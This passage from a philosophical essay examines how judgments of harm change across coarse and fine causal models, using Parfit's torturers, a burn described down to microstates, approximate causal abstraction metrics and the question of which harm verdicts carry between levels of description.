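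For the headaches, Beckers and colleagues suggest treating the single person who dies as a group that suffers disproportionately. But because α is a fixed number, enough headaches still outweigh the death. If a death counts as 1, a headache as one millionth and α as 100, the death has a total of 101, while 200 million headaches have a total of 200. A larger α only raises the number of headaches needed.

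Their example of forced organ donation also relies on a contestable choice of default. Five patients will die without transplants, and a hospital could save them by kidnapping Billy, a healthy passer-by, and taking his organs. Beckers and colleagues say that if the default for everyone is to continue in their current state of health, taking Billy's organs harms him, while leaving him alone harms no one. This holds only if each patient's default is dying of the illness. If the default is being alive, leaving Billy alone harms all five, because taking his organs would have saved them, and kidnapping him does less harm in the plain sum, 1 against 5.

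The group penalty can reverse this result, but only in a small enough population. Among the six people, Billy's harm exceeds the average by 5/6 if the hospital takes his organs, and each patient's harm exceeds the average by 1/6 if the hospital does not. With β at 0.5, the penalty therefore applies only to the kidnapping, and any α above 4 rules it out. In a city of 100,000, both differences are almost exactly 1. Unless β lies in the tiny gap between them, the penalty applies either way and the choice again depends on the plain sum.

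### A thousand switches

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. In the Bad Old Days, each torturer inflicted severe pain on one victim. Now each presses a button that slightly raises the current to all thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

Consider one victim, and let each of the thousand people add one unit of current to her machine. Let n be the total, which is actually 1,000. Suppose first that the model divides pain into two levels, with severe pain (utility 0) from 500 units and no severe pain (utility 1) below that. The default utility is 1 and the default action is not to press. (The calculations on this case come from no published source.)

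No single press harms the victim, because the total would still be 999 units without it, and the only things that can be held fixed are other presses that really happened. Stopping 500 people would leave 500 units, which still cause severe pain, but stopping 501 would leave 499, which don't. So under H1 and H2, every set of 501 presses harms her, and no other set does. There are about 2.7 × 10²⁹⁹ such sets, and every press belongs to more than half of them.

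Now suppose the model records each level n from 0 to 1,000 as a separate outcome with utility 1 − n/1000. If any single press had not happened, the victim's utility would have been 0.001 instead of 0. So each press harms her by 0.001 on the comparative account, under all three conditions of the Beckers-Chockler-Halpern definition, and according to the formula of Richens and colleagues.

The two scales correspond to two explanations Parfit gave for why the torturers act wrongly. As *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (2021) describes them, one appeals to the imperceptible suffering that each torturer adds, and the other to what the torturers "together do", even if no single torturer causes any pain. If small harms add up across victims, then on the first explanation each torturer is as bad as one from the Bad Old Days, because a harm of 0.001 to each of a thousand victims adds up to 1.

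The finer scale changes the verdict on a single press because it assigns a different utility to the victim's pain. If we instead divide each outcome into parts that keep its original utility, any intervention, with any witness, leaves the person with the same utility in both models. H1 and H3 compare only utilities, so they carry over. H2 requires a contrast outcome with a higher utility. If either model has one, the other has an outcome with the same utility, which also differs from the actual outcome. A single event always meets the minimality condition AC3, so the verdict on it and the amount of harm are the same in both models. The comparative account and the formula also give the same results, since they depend only on utilities.

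The two-level model can therefore list all 1,001 levels of current without making any single press harmful, as long as every level from 500 up has utility 0. A press becomes harmful only if someone judges that 1,000 units are worse for the victim than 999. Measuring the current cannot settle whether they are, though few people would agree that 1,000 units hurt no more than 500.

### Do larger groups still count?

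On the thousand-level scale, each press is harmful by itself, and whether AC3 excludes larger sets of presses depends on its exact wording. In the main text of *Quantifying Harm*, a set of events fails AC3 only if a smaller set would have led to *the same* contrasting outcome. Stopping 501 presses leaves 499 units, and stopping fewer leaves more, so the set of 501 passes and harms the victim by 0.501. Similarly, every set of k presses harms her by k/1000, and all the presses together harm her by 1.

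In the appendix, Beckers and colleagues restate the definition so that the contrasting outcome can vary. A set then fails if some smaller set would have led to *any* better outcome. Each press alone would have led to a slightly better one, so only single presses count. Nothing in the model therefore harms the victim by more than 0.001, even though the torturers took her from no pain to the worst pain on the scale.

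The wording in the main text has a different fault, which is that relabelling outcomes can change its verdict even when every utility stays the same. If we return to the two-level scale and label each level of current separately, the set of 502 presses now counts as harming the victim, because stopping 502 presses leaves 498 units and stopping fewer does not. Before the relabelling it did not count, because stopping 501 presses was enough to reach "no severe pain". The wording in the appendix avoids this problem because it depends on outcomes only through their utilities. So the proof about single events extends to groups under the appendix's wording but not under the main text's.

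On the comparative account, the thousand presses together harmed the victim by 1 on either scale, since both scales assign a utility of 1 to no current and 0 to full current. But because the account has no minimality condition, it also implies that the thousand presses and a passing cyclist's sneeze together harmed her.

Adding up the harms of single presses also doesn't reliably give the harm done by the group. On the thousand-level scale, the sum happens to be right because utility falls in equal steps. On the two-level scale, if exactly 500 people press, the pain depends on each press, so each person harms the victim by 1 and the sum is 500. If 501 press, the sum is 0.

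Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, considers giving each person an equal share of the total result, so that the shares always add up to the total. He rejects this because a share has no particular connection to the difference that the person's act makes. If five people save 25 lives that four of them could have saved, each has a share of five lives. Relying on shares, the fifth person could then justify joining the rescue instead of saving someone else, who dies.

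### Can a harm be too small to feel?

The thousand-level scale assumes that each unit of current makes the victim worse off, even if she can't feel the difference. Parfit accepted imperceptible harms, but Kagan finds them hard to believe where the only harm is pain. He imagines a victim who cannot tell whether 777 or 778 switches are on, and doubts that it makes sense to say the last switch increased her pain.

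Kagan nevertheless denies that all the steps could be imperceptible. Asked whether she is in pain with no switches on, the victim answers no. If no additional switch changes how she feels, she must also answer no with one switch on, with two, and so on up to a thousand. But with a thousand on she is in agony and answers yes, so at least one step must feel different from the one before. The difference may be slight. Perhaps she reports mild discomfort eleven times out of a hundred instead of ten, or notices the change only when she compares each state with having no current at all.

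If Kagan is right, the scale has somewhere between two and a thousand levels. Suppose the victim's pain rises every 50 units, in 20 equal steps. If all thousand people press, the total just reaches the twentieth step, so each press harms her by 0.05. If 990 press, no single press harms her, and her pain would be lower only if at least 41 of them had not pressed.

Kagan answers such cases by considering the effect each person can expect to have. His example is a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. A purchase makes a difference only if the day's sales come to an exact multiple of 25. The chance of that is one in 25, but when it happens, the purchase affects 25 chickens. So on average, buying one chicken causes one chicken to suffer.

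The same calculation applies to the switches. Suppose a person has no idea how many of the other 999 people will press, so that every number from 0 to 999 is equally likely. If u(n) is the victim's utility at n units and never rises with the current, the expected harm of pressing is

(1/1000) · Σ [u(n) − u(n+1)] = (u(0) − u(1000))/1000 = 0.001,

where the sum runs from n = 0 to n = 999. All the intermediate terms cancel. The expected harm is therefore 0.001 with two levels of pain, 20 or a thousand, and a person deciding whether to press doesn't need to know which scale is right.

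This agreement depends on not knowing what the others will do. Suppose she knows that at least 900 others will press, with every number from 900 to 999 equally likely. The expected harm is still 0.001 on the 20-level and thousand-level scales, but it is 0 on the two-level scale, because the total will pass 500 without her. Kagan accepts this consequence. He says that if a customer knows exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today, consequentialists have no objection to her buying the 67th.

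Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against this appeal to expected consequences. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), he points out that people might learn about buffers in a supply chain and become confident that their own purchase is far from any threshold. The post also reports that the philosopher Julia Nefsky, who has argued against Kagan since 2011, is sceptical that expected value can explain why an individual should care, since such cases offer either an extremely small chance of making a difference or a chance of making only a very tiny one. Judging harm after the event is harder still, because everyone then knows how many people pressed. The judgment can no longer rely on expected harm, so the answer depends on the scale.

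Mattias Gunnemyr disputes Kagan's claim that some step must feel different, arguing that the thresholds Kagan needs may not be perceptible. In that case, crossing one would not count as a harm if only perceptible differences matter. He also examines two variants of the argument. One assumes that if a victim cannot tell a first state from a second, or the second from a third, she cannot tell the first from the third, which may not be true of human senses. The other assumes that a comparison with some further state will always reveal the difference.

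In *Against the no-difference argument*, Elga (2023) tests two claims together without relying on what the victim can perceive or report. The first is that no level of the machine is worse for the victim than the level just below it. The second is that an act is permissible if only the victim's well-being is at stake and, whatever the facts are, she is no worse off than if the act had not occurred.

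Suppose a fair lottery with a thousand tickets will set the machine to a level from 0 to 999. Someone can replace it with one in which every ticket gives a level one higher, from 1 to 1,000. If both claims are true, the replacement is permissible, because whichever ticket wins, the victim is no worse off than under the old lottery. Elga adds that a permissible replacement of this kind cannot make the victim's prospects worse. But the two lotteries give the same chance of each level from 1 to 999. They differ only in that the new one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of the worst torture, while the old one had a 1 in 1,000 chance of no current. The victim's prospects are clearly worse, so the two claims cannot both be true.

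Elga uses the same lotteries as the calculation of expected harm, but he does not need to put numbers on pain or say which level is worse than the one below it. On some views of vagueness, it is true that one of the levels is worse, even though this is not true of any particular level.

If such a view is correct, it may be indeterminate whether a given press harmed the victim, just as it was indeterminate whether a rise in total cholesterol harmed the patient. But indeterminacy need not excuse the torturer. A post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre considers a choice between two acts. There is definitely no reason to do the first, and it is indeterminate whether there is a reason not to do it. There are no reasons for or against the second. The post argues that, if nothing else is at stake, one should definitely choose the second. A torturer with no reason to press the button should therefore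 not press it, even if there is no fact about whether pressing it would hurt anyone.

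## A burn described molecule by molecule

The torture victim's machine had a thousand levels of current. A kilogram of iron has about 10²⁵ atoms, so a frying pan allows far more detail. Suppose a child puts her hand on a pan at 180 °C and burns it. In a coarse model, T is the pan's temperature and B is 1 if the hand burns:

B = 1 if T ≥ 70, and B = 0 otherwise.

An unhurt hand has utility 1 and a burnt one 0, the default utility is 1, and the default action is to leave the pan at 20 °C. Under all three definitions, the heat harmed the child. (This model, its variants and the calculations on them come from no published source.)

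The more detailed model replaces the temperature with M, the position and velocity of every atom in the pan. Physicists call each value of M a microstate. A microstate determines the temperature, which reflects the average energy of the atoms' motion, but each temperature corresponds to an enormous number of microstates.

### When the extra detail makes no difference

Suppose first that all microstates at a given temperature affect the hand in the same way. The coarse model is then an exact abstraction of the fine one. The claim that 180 °C rather than 20 °C harmed the child is definite, because every microstate at 20 °C would have left her unhurt. The philosopher James Woodward calls the molecular detail in such a case conditionally irrelevant, because changing the molecules without changing the temperature would not affect whether the hand burns.

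Someone might still object that the atoms did the harm and the heat did nothing. Philosophers call this the exclusion problem and usually discuss it in relation to minds and brains. List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-reductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle*, describe the principle behind it, which is that a higher-level property cannot cause an effect if it depends on a physical property that is sufficient for that effect. They argue that this principle is true in some cases and false in others.

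On a difference-making account of causation, an effect must be present in the closest situations where its cause is present, and absent in the closest situations where its cause is absent. In the closest situation without the pan's exact microstate, a few atoms are slightly displaced, but the pan is still hot and the hand still burns, so the microstate made no difference. In the closest situation where the pan is below 70 °C, the hand is unhurt, so the heat did make a difference. When an effect does not depend on how its higher-level cause is realised, as here, the heat excludes the microstate as a cause, rather than the other way round.

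Stephen Yablo gave a related argument in *Mental Causation* (1992). A pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet colour was enough to make her peck, but she would have pecked at any other red too, so Yablo counts the redness as the cause. He holds that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, with neither too much detail nor too little. For the burn, the microstate and "180 °C" are both too specific, "the pan had some temperature" is too general, and "the pan was at 70 °C or more" is about right.

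The definitions of harm do not require proportionality. Both the comparative account and H2 need only *some* alternative that would have left the child better off, and M has many cold values. So both the microstate and the heat harmed her. If we used the closest alternative, "180 °C" would not count as harming her, because 179 °C burns too. Allowing any alternative therefore preserves the verdict when a modeller divides the cause more finely, but it also lets irrelevant detail into the description of what harmed her.

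The minimality condition AC3 can remove this detail, but only if the detail has its own variable. Suppose we split M into the temperature T and a variable R for everything else about the atoms. T is a cause by itself, so the pair "T = 180 and R = r" fails AC3, and only the heat harms the child. If the single variable M holds all this information, AC3 has nothing to remove. If each atom has its own variable, stopping any one atom leaves the pan hot, so only large sets of atoms do harm, as with the torturers' switches. If energy is proportional to absolute temperature, the sets that do harm are the minimal ones that carry more than about 24% of the pan's energy.

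In *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, Shapiro agrees with List and Menzies that the exclusion problem relies on a biased conception of causation. But he thinks they put too much weight on the distinction between higher-level properties that are sensitive to how they are realised and those that are not. The pan illustrates one difficulty with this distinction, because its temperature counts as sensitive if we apply the distinction strictly.

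### Hot pans that would not burn

A pan's temperature fixes the average energy of its atoms but not where that energy is. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, imagine setting a room to 70 °F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. Similarly, the pan could average 180 °C but be cold where the child touches it, or average 20 °C but be hot enough there to burn her.

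Such microstates are extremely rare. Statistical mechanics treats all microstates with the same total energy as equally likely. On that assumption, the chance that a given gram of iron in a large pan at 20 °C has the energy of a gram at 70 °C is 1 divided by a number with almost 2 × 10²⁰ digits.

Yet the test we used for cholesterol counts a claim of harm as definite only if all realisers of the contrast give the same result. A few realisers of 20 °C would have burnt her, so the claim that the heat harmed her is not definite. Hardly any everyday claim of harm would pass this test, so a usable one has to tolerate some exceptions.

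Adam Elga found that rare microstates also undermine a standard account of what "would have" means. David Lewis held that "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C happens in the possible world most similar to ours in which A happens. He expected this definition to make later events depend on earlier ones but not the reverse. *Counterfactuals, Dispositions, and Conscious Experience* (2001), Elga's doctoral thesis, argues that the account fails because it leaves out the direction in which entropy increases.

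In Elga's example, Gretta cracks an egg into a hot frying pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 it has cooked. The basic laws let us calculate backwards as well as forwards, so from the exact state at 8:05 we can work back to the crack and the raw egg. But if we first shift a few particles very slightly, the calculation almost certainly leads to a strange history in which Gretta never cracked a raw egg, because the egg uncooks only if its particles are in a very special arrangement. So there is a possible world that matches ours exactly after 8:05, needs only a tiny violation of the laws, and contains no crack. By Lewis's criteria, this world is about as similar to ours as the one in which Gretta leaves the egg in the refrigerator. Lewis's account therefore does not imply that without the crack there would have been no cooked egg.

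The same argument applies to the child. In some possible world, the pan was never hot, but the burn and everything after it still happen. On Lewis's account, we then cannot say that she would have been unhurt if the pan had been cold.

Jeffrey Dunn defends Lewis in *Fried Eggs, Thermodynamics, and the Special Sciences* (2011). He proposes that similarity between worlds should also depend on the laws of the special sciences, which he takes to include the second law of thermodynamics. A world in which burns form without heat would then be much less similar to ours. A causal model gets the same result more simply, because an intervention sets the temperature and the equations run only from cause to effect. But a modeller who writes "B = 0 if T is below 70" has already decided to ignore the exceptional microstates.

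Elga's argument depends on processes that are extremely sensitive to small changes in their *final* state, whereas small changes in the initial state usually matter much less. As he points out in the same thesis, a rock dropped into hydrofluoric acid dissolves almost regardless of what is happening far away.

### How wrong is the coarse model?

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern think high-level models in science are generally only approximately right. Their main example is El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that an earlier research team modelled using a few coarse states of wind and sea temperature. The model's predictions were close to the detailed ones but not identical.

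To measure the gap, they take the two sides of the commuting condition and calculate how far apart they are. The notation is the same as before, except that D is a distance between coarse states, which the modeller chooses. The distance between the models is

d = min over τ′ of max over i and u of D(τ(F(u, i)), C(τ′(u), ω(i))).

The modeller chooses the translation of contexts that minimizes the largest disagreement over all allowed interventions and contexts. If that disagreement is d, the coarse model is an *α-approximate abstraction* when d ≤ α and an exact abstraction when d = 0.

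This worst-case measure is too strict for the pan, since a single microstate that fails to burn is enough to give the maximum distance. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern observe that people often use an abstraction precisely to leave out such rare cases. They also note that we often know roughly how an intervention works. A heater with a fan, for example, probably warms a room evenly. So they add a probability P(i | j) that the fine intervention i is the one that carries out the coarse intervention j, and they average:

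d = min over τ′ of max over j of Σ P(u) Σ P(i | j) · D(τ(F(u, i)), C(τ′(u), j)),

where the first sum runs over contexts u and the second over fine interventions i.

A toy pan has 20 patches, each either hot or cold. A thermometer shows only N, the number of hot patches. The child's hand covers three patches and burns if at least two of them are hot. The coarse equation is B = 1 if N ≥ 10. The allowed interventions set N to 18 or 2, and all arrangements with the same N are equally likely. D is 1 if the coarse and patch-level models disagree about the burn and 0 if they agree.

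With 18 hot patches, the child avoids a burn only if both cold patches are under her hand. Of the 190 pairs of patches, 3 lie under it, so the coarse model is wrong with probability 3/190, or about 1.6%. With 2 hot patches, she burns only if both are under her hand, which also has probability 3/190. The worst-case distance is 1, and the averaged distance is 0.016.

Suppose the pan has 18 hot patches and she burns her hand. The claim that 18 hot patches rather than 2 harmed her has a 1.6% probability of being false. The formula of Richens and colleagues gives a harm of 187/190, or about 0.98, compared with 1 in the coarse model.

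In general, if D is the difference in the person's utility, the coarse model gets her average utility under each of the two actions wrong by at most α. Its estimate of her expected harm can then be off by at most 2α, because max{0, x} never changes by more than x does. In the toy pan, before anyone knows how the patches are arranged, the expected harm of 18 hot patches rather than 2 is below the coarse figure of 1 by 1 − (187/190)² ≈ 0.031, within the limit of 0.032.

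The rule limits the error in the amount of harm, but a slight error can still turn a verdict of harm into one of no harm. With the worst-case measure, the error can't change the comparative verdict if the person's loss in the coarse model is greater than 2α, but it can if the loss is smaller. For the same guarantee under H2, the actual outcome must also be below the default by more than α, and the modeller must have checked the intervention that holds the witness fixed.

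An average can also be a poor guide to unusual cases. If the model is wrong in 1.6% of all cases, it could be wrong in 80% of the 2% that share some feature. The average depends on how probable each realiser is. If the stove always heats one side of the pan, cold spots are no longer rare, and the case becomes more like that of total cholesterol, whose realisers differ systematically.

We could remove every exception by redefining "hot" to mean "in a microstate that would burn the child". The abstraction would then be exact, but we would learn almost nothing from "the heat harmed her". *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a similar problem with early accounts of when a physical system carries out a computation. These accounts required only some mapping between the system's states and the computation's, and a series of "triviality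 arguments" convinced many philosophers that this was too permissive. Defining "hot" by temperature avoids the problem because we can measure temperature without knowing who gets burnt.

### Tests on simulated systems

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested whether measures of causal abstraction can distinguish good coarse models from bad ones. They built ten systems for which experts agree on the correct high-level description: a gas, a population of predators and prey, heat spreading in one and in two dimensions, a magnet, a small neural network compiled from a known program, a gene network from a fly embryo, two electronic circuits and the MOS 6502 processor. One heat system consists of 1,000 particles moving randomly in a box. The standard heat equation describes their collective behavior, and the coarse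 model records how many are in each of 50 bins.

For each system they also made invalid versions, for example by setting the rate at which heat spreads to zero. They compared more than thirty measures. Some check only whether the two models' outputs match. Others compare how the outputs respond to the inputs, what information the models carry, or the effects of interventions. On a scale from 0 to 1, they wanted a measure to score a correct description at most 0.10 and an incorrect one at least 0.15.

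Their own measure, the *Causal Abstraction Error*, is the average of

D(C(τ′(u), j), τ(F(u, i)))

over coarse interventions j, fine interventions i that carry them out, and contexts u. The averaged distance of Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern instead takes the worst coarse intervention. Méloux and colleagues also add random noise to the fine variables that the coarse model omits, to check that they really have no effect on the rest.

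Only some of the measures based on interventions reliably separated valid from invalid descriptions, and none of the other measures did. In six further experiments, each built around one hidden fault, the Causal Abstraction Error was the only measure to detect every fault. One fault was a backup route to the outcome that opened only when two omitted variables took different values. The Causal Abstraction Error detected this fault only with the added noise. A backup route of this kind can reverse a comparative verdict of harm.

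Another fault was a wrong intermediate step. The true chain was m = 2x and z = m + 3, and the false one was m = 3x and z = (2/3)m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3, so their values of z differ only when someone sets m directly. Setting m to 3 gives z = 6 in the true chain and z = 5 in the false one. H2 often depends on interventions like this.

The gas shows how the error behaves as a coarse law begins to fail. The fine model simulates 128 particles that attract and repel one another. The coarse models are the ideal gas law, which ignores these forces, and the van der Waals equation, which partly corrects for them. The errors for a thin gas were small:

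| Quantity predicted | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure, from volume and temperature | 0.0231 | 0.0135 |
| Volume, from pressure and temperature | 0.0397 | 0.0520 |
| Temperature, from pressure and volume | 0.0278 | 0.0435 |

Méloux and colleagues describe the van der Waals equation as slightly more accurate in most conditions, but in these figures it is better only at predicting pressure. Each figure uses just ten samples, so the differences may be noise. The larger changes are clearer. As the density rose, the ideal gas law's error grew steadily, while the van der Waals equation stayed accurate for longer. Both failed almost completely above a density of 0.45 in the simulation's units, and they also failed at low temperatures, where the particles cluster. Before relying on a coarse model to judge harm, it would help to know how close the case is to conditions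 where the model fails.

Around 30 sampled interventions were enough to expose most of the invalid models, but rare errors take more. In a test with the neural network, which ranks the numbers in a list, the false description failed only when the first number was the smallest. This has probability 1/ℓ for a list of ℓ numbers, and detecting the error reliably took about 2.5ℓ interventions. Finding an exception that occurs once in a million cases would therefore take millions of trials, and no feasible test would find a pan that burns someone at 20 °C.

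The tests also provide little evidence about harm to individuals. All the coarse models are deterministic, and where the fine model has its own randomness, as in the gas, the tests compare distributions of outcomes. Méloux and colleagues leave comparing matched individual cases to future work. Two models can match on every distribution but differ on who was harmed, as with the two treatments that had the same survival rate.

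### If everything is a cause

So far the outcome has had only two possible values, burned or not burned. Suppose the model also describes the hand atom by atom, and let O be the hand's exact state one minute after the child touches the pan. O would have been different without the heat, but it would also have been at least slightly different without the lorry that drove past the house, because the vibrations changed the paths of some atoms. By the but-for test, the causes of O therefore include the heat, the lorry, and almost every earlier event whose influence could have reached the hand.

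Bertrand Russell went further in *On the Notion of Cause* (1913). He called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age", which had survived, like the monarchy, only because people wrongly supposed that it did no harm. He objected to the philosophers' principle that the same cause always produces the same effect. If we describe a cause loosely, something may intervene before the effect occurs, and if we include enough of the surroundings to guarantee the effect, the cause is so detailed that it will probably never happen again. Russell also argued that advanced physics doesn't use causes. For bodies moving under gravity, "there is merely a formula", which determines earlier states from later ones just as well as later from earlier.

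Nancy Cartwright replied in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979) that we need causes to distinguish effective strategies from ineffective ones. Cooling the pan protects the child's hand, while cooling only the thermometer changes the reading without protecting her. Judea Pearl accepts a version of Russell's point, holding that causes disappear from a model of the whole universe because nothing is left outside it to intervene. But a model of a pan and a hand leaves out nearly everything, including the person who could turn off the stove, so it can still include causes. The philosopher David Albert traces the direction of causation to the extremely low entropy of the early universe, so physics may supply that direction even if its basic laws don't.

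The argument about the lorry has a more direct answer when it is applied to harm. Without the lorry, the atoms would have been arranged differently, but the child would have had the same burn and the same utility. As with the torture victim, describing the outcome in more detail adds no harm if the utilities stay the same. So the lorry is an actual cause of the exact outcome, but it did not harm her.

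This answer fails if the utilities also become more fine-grained. Suppose each damaged skin cell lowers the child's utility a little. The lorry's vibrations could have led to a few more damaged cells or a few fewer, with no reason to expect either. So about half of all such remote events would count as harming her, by trivial amounts. A modeller can avoid this by judging that a few cells make no difference to how well off she is.

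Over longer periods, even a coarse outcome can depend on remote events. Suppose a neighbour sneezed a year before the accident, and the effects spread until they changed the timing of thousands of small events, including when the child reached for the pan. Suppose also that her chance of such a burn in a year is 1 in 1,000 with or without the sneeze, and that whether she burns her hand in one case is independent of whether she does in the other. Since she did burn it, the probability that she would not have burned it without the sneeze is 0.999. The formula of Richens and colleagues then gives a harm of 0.999, almost the same as for the heat. On the comparative account and under H1 to H3, the sneeze very probably harmed her.

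One difference is that the sneeze did not change the chance of a burn, while the heat raised it from almost 0 to almost 1. Before the accident, the sneeze was as likely to prevent a burn as to cause one, so its expected harm and expected benefit were both 0.001 × 0.999. A definition of harm that also required an event to make the injury more likely would clear the neighbour. None of the three definitions requires this, so anyone using them can clear him only by leaving the sneeze out of the model.

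## What the cases share: which verdicts carry over from one level to another

Investigators who ask why a machine hurt someone rarely have a complete description of it. In *Counterfactual Causality from First Principles?*, Gössler, Sokolsky and Stefani (2017) imagine a patient who gets an overdose from a pain-relief pump. The pump may have run slightly fast, the safety interlock may have reacted late, or the patient may have been unusually sensitive to the drug. An engineer would like to find the cause in a small model and trust that it is also a cause in the real system. They therefore propose that a theory of causation should relate predictably to abstraction, and they name two properties such a theory might have. *Correctness* means every cause in the abstract model corresponds to a cause in the detailed one. *Completeness* means every cause in the detailed model, described coarsely, is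 a cause in the abstract one.

Gössler and colleagues did not prove correctness or completeness for any definition, and they knew of no work on the question for models built from equations. Beckers and Halpern, who defined constructive abstraction soon afterwards, also left the question of how actual causation applies across models to future work. For harm, correctness largely holds, but completeness often fails.

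### What carries down

Suppose the coarse model is a constructive abstraction of the fine one, so that each coarse variable summarises its own separate group of fine variables. Let X be the coarse action, with actual value x, and O the coarse outcome. The person's utility and her default depend only on O. (The following claim and its proof come from no published source.)

- If x harms her on the comparative account, compared with an alternative x′, then the fine-level action harms her by the same amount compared with every realiser of x′.
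- If x harms her under H1 and H2, with the variables W as witness, then the fine-level action satisfies H1, AC1 and AC2 compared with every realiser of x′. The witness is the whole group of fine variables behind W, held at their actual values.

To prove the first part, let z′ be any realiser of x′, and suppose we set the whole group behind X to z′. The other groups remain free, so the fine states compatible with this setting map onto exactly the coarse states in which X = x′, and the matching coarse intervention is X ← x′. By the commuting condition, the coarse description of the fine model's outcome is the same as that of the coarse model's prediction. Utility depends only on that description, so the person's loss is the same in both models.

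For the second part, we also have to match the witness. The actual fine state maps to the actual coarse state, so the actual values of the fine variables behind W together map to the actual coarse value w. Holding them at those values while setting the action to z′ corresponds to the coarse intervention X ← x′, W ← w. The outcome is the one the coarse model predicts, which is better for her than what happened, so AC2 holds. H1 compares the same utility with the same default at both levels. H3 holds nothing fixed, so the first part covers it. Strict harm therefore also carries down to the whole fine-level action.

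On the comparative account, the argument also works in reverse. If some fine-level alternative would have left her better off, so would the coarse action it falls under. Verdicts of harm and of no harm therefore carry over in both directions for the action taken as a whole. Harm measured against the default action also carries over, provided the probabilities meet the same condition as for the two treatments.

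In the earlier cases, the verdict reversed because one of these assumptions failed. Total cholesterol is not an abstraction of LDL and HDL, Betty's two rescues had different utilities, and the two-option model of the car left out the alert.

The requirement that each variable has its own group also matters. Beckers and Halpern describe a grid of 100 by 100 pixels and a coarse model that records how many pixels are black in the upper half and how many in the left half. The upper left quarter counts towards both numbers, so they can never differ by more than 2,500, and setting one restricts the values the other can take. Suppose the picture gave a viewer a seizure. We cannot ask what would have happened with fewer black pixels in the upper half and nothing else fixed, because that intervention has no counterpart in the fine model. Holding the left-half number at its actual value makes some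 of these questions meaningful, but not all. For example, if the left half has 2,000 black pixels, the upper half cannot have 5,000. Beckers and Halpern note that a single count for the two halves together avoids the problem.

### Which part of the action takes the blame

The claim leaves out the minimality condition, AC3. A single coarse action always meets it, but the group of fine variables that make up the action may not. In the case of the neighbour's illness, the total discharge of 2 units consisted of two discharges, each a cause by itself, so the pair was not minimal.

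Some part of the fine-level action must still harm her, at least if the group is finite. The whole group could have been different in a way that, with some witness, gives her a better outcome, so there is a smallest part of it for which this is true. That part is not empty, because holding variables at their actual values changes nothing. It meets AC3 as well as the other conditions, so it harms her.

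A harm that is strict in the coarse model may not be strict in the detailed one. In the stronger-standby case, pipe A discharges 1 unit and pipe B stays closed, but pipe B would have released 2 units if pipe A had been shut. The neighbour is mildly ill. The inspector, who records only the total, finds that a total of 1 rather than 0 strictly harmed the neighbour by 0.5, since a total of 0 would have left her well. In the detailed model, the pair "A = 1 and B = 0" also leaves her worse off than if both pipes had been closed, but AC3 excludes the pair because pipe A's discharge is already a cause by itself. That discharge harms her, but not strictly, because shutting pipe A would have opened pipe B.

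The inspector's model therefore hides the operator's defence that the alternative was worse, even though the model is a constructive abstraction. This doesn't contradict the proof, which concerned both pipes together. A coarse verdict about the discharge applies to the whole of it, so holding one operator responsible requires evaluating his part separately.

### Harm that the summary hides

Harm in the fine model can be absent from the coarse model because a fine witness may hold fixed only some of the variables that make up a coarse variable. If fixing them leaves only one value possible for the coarse variable, this corresponds to setting the coarse variable to that value. If it leaves every value possible, it corresponds to doing nothing. If it leaves several values possible but not all, as shutting pipe A alone does for the inspector, it doesn't correspond to any intervention in the coarse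 model.

Batman's heart attack is an example. In the detailed model, S is 1 if his heart stops and K is 1 if the cannonball kills him. Let G be the number of these fatal processes, S + K, which can be 0, 1 or 2, and let the coarse model contain only H, C, G and D, where H is the heart attack and C the cannonball's arrival. Its equations are

G = 1 if H = 1 or C = 1, and G = 0 otherwise,
D = 1 if G ≥ 1, and D = 0 otherwise.

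G can equal 2 only if an intervention sets it to 2. This coarse model is a constructive abstraction of the detailed one. Every intervention on H, C, D or the whole pair (S, K) gives the same result in both models, but setting S or K alone doesn't correspond to any intervention in the coarse model.

In the coarse model, the heart attack does Batman no harm under H2. Without it, G would still be 1 because of the cannonball, and holding G or C at its actual value of 1 keeps him dead. In the detailed model, holding K at 0 saves him, so the heart attack harmed him. Holding K at 0 leaves G at 0 or 1 but rules out 2, so the commuting condition doesn't apply to it. The mother who had to choose between two children was in the same position, since the number of surviving children summarises two variables and the witness holds only one of them. (The Batman calculation comes from no published source,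 and neither does the result about two-valued variables below.)

A witness for harm in the detailed model also works in the coarse model if it has a counterpart there, just as a coarse witness works in the detailed model. Variables that the coarse model omits entirely can't help show harm, because, like the gauge on the stream, they affect nothing that the coarse model includes. So a coarse model's no-harm verdict is open to doubt only when one of its summary variables has at least three values and someone could hold fixed part of what that variable summarises.

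If every coarse variable has just two values, a partial setting leaves one or both of them possible, so it always has a coarse counterpart. Suppose that changing part of the fine-level action, with some witness, would have given the person a better outcome. In the matching coarse intervention, every variable other than X is either free or held at its actual value. X must be set to a new value, because otherwise nothing would change. So the coarse action harms her too. Under H1 and H2, the coarse action then harms her exactly when some part of the fine-level action does.

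This result applies to few two-valued summaries. If G recorded only whether Batman suffered *some* fatal process, holding K at 0 would leave both values of G possible and so would correspond to no intervention on G. But if the cannonball arrives and there is no heart attack, holding K at 0 saves him, so this simpler summary is not an abstraction. Beckers and Halpern give a similar example with three fine variables and two coarse ones. Each coarse variable records whether at least one of two fine variables is 1, and X₃ is included in both. Setting X₃ to 0 corresponds to no intervention on the coarse variables, although it can change both of them. They restore the abstraction by allowing only interventions that set X₃ to 0. This is a serious limitation for judging harm, because it excludes any witness that leaves X₃ alone or holds it at 1.

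### Two descriptions of a lamp

Gössler and colleagues would probably blame these failures on the definition of cause. They object that its verdicts depend on how a modeller writes the equations, and they borrow an example in which three people each set a dial to −1, 0 or 1. A lamp is on whenever at least two dials match. The lamp can also be described as on whenever at least one of the three values is unused, since the dials use all three values only if they all differ. Ann sets her dial to 1 and the other two set theirs to −1, so the lamp is on.

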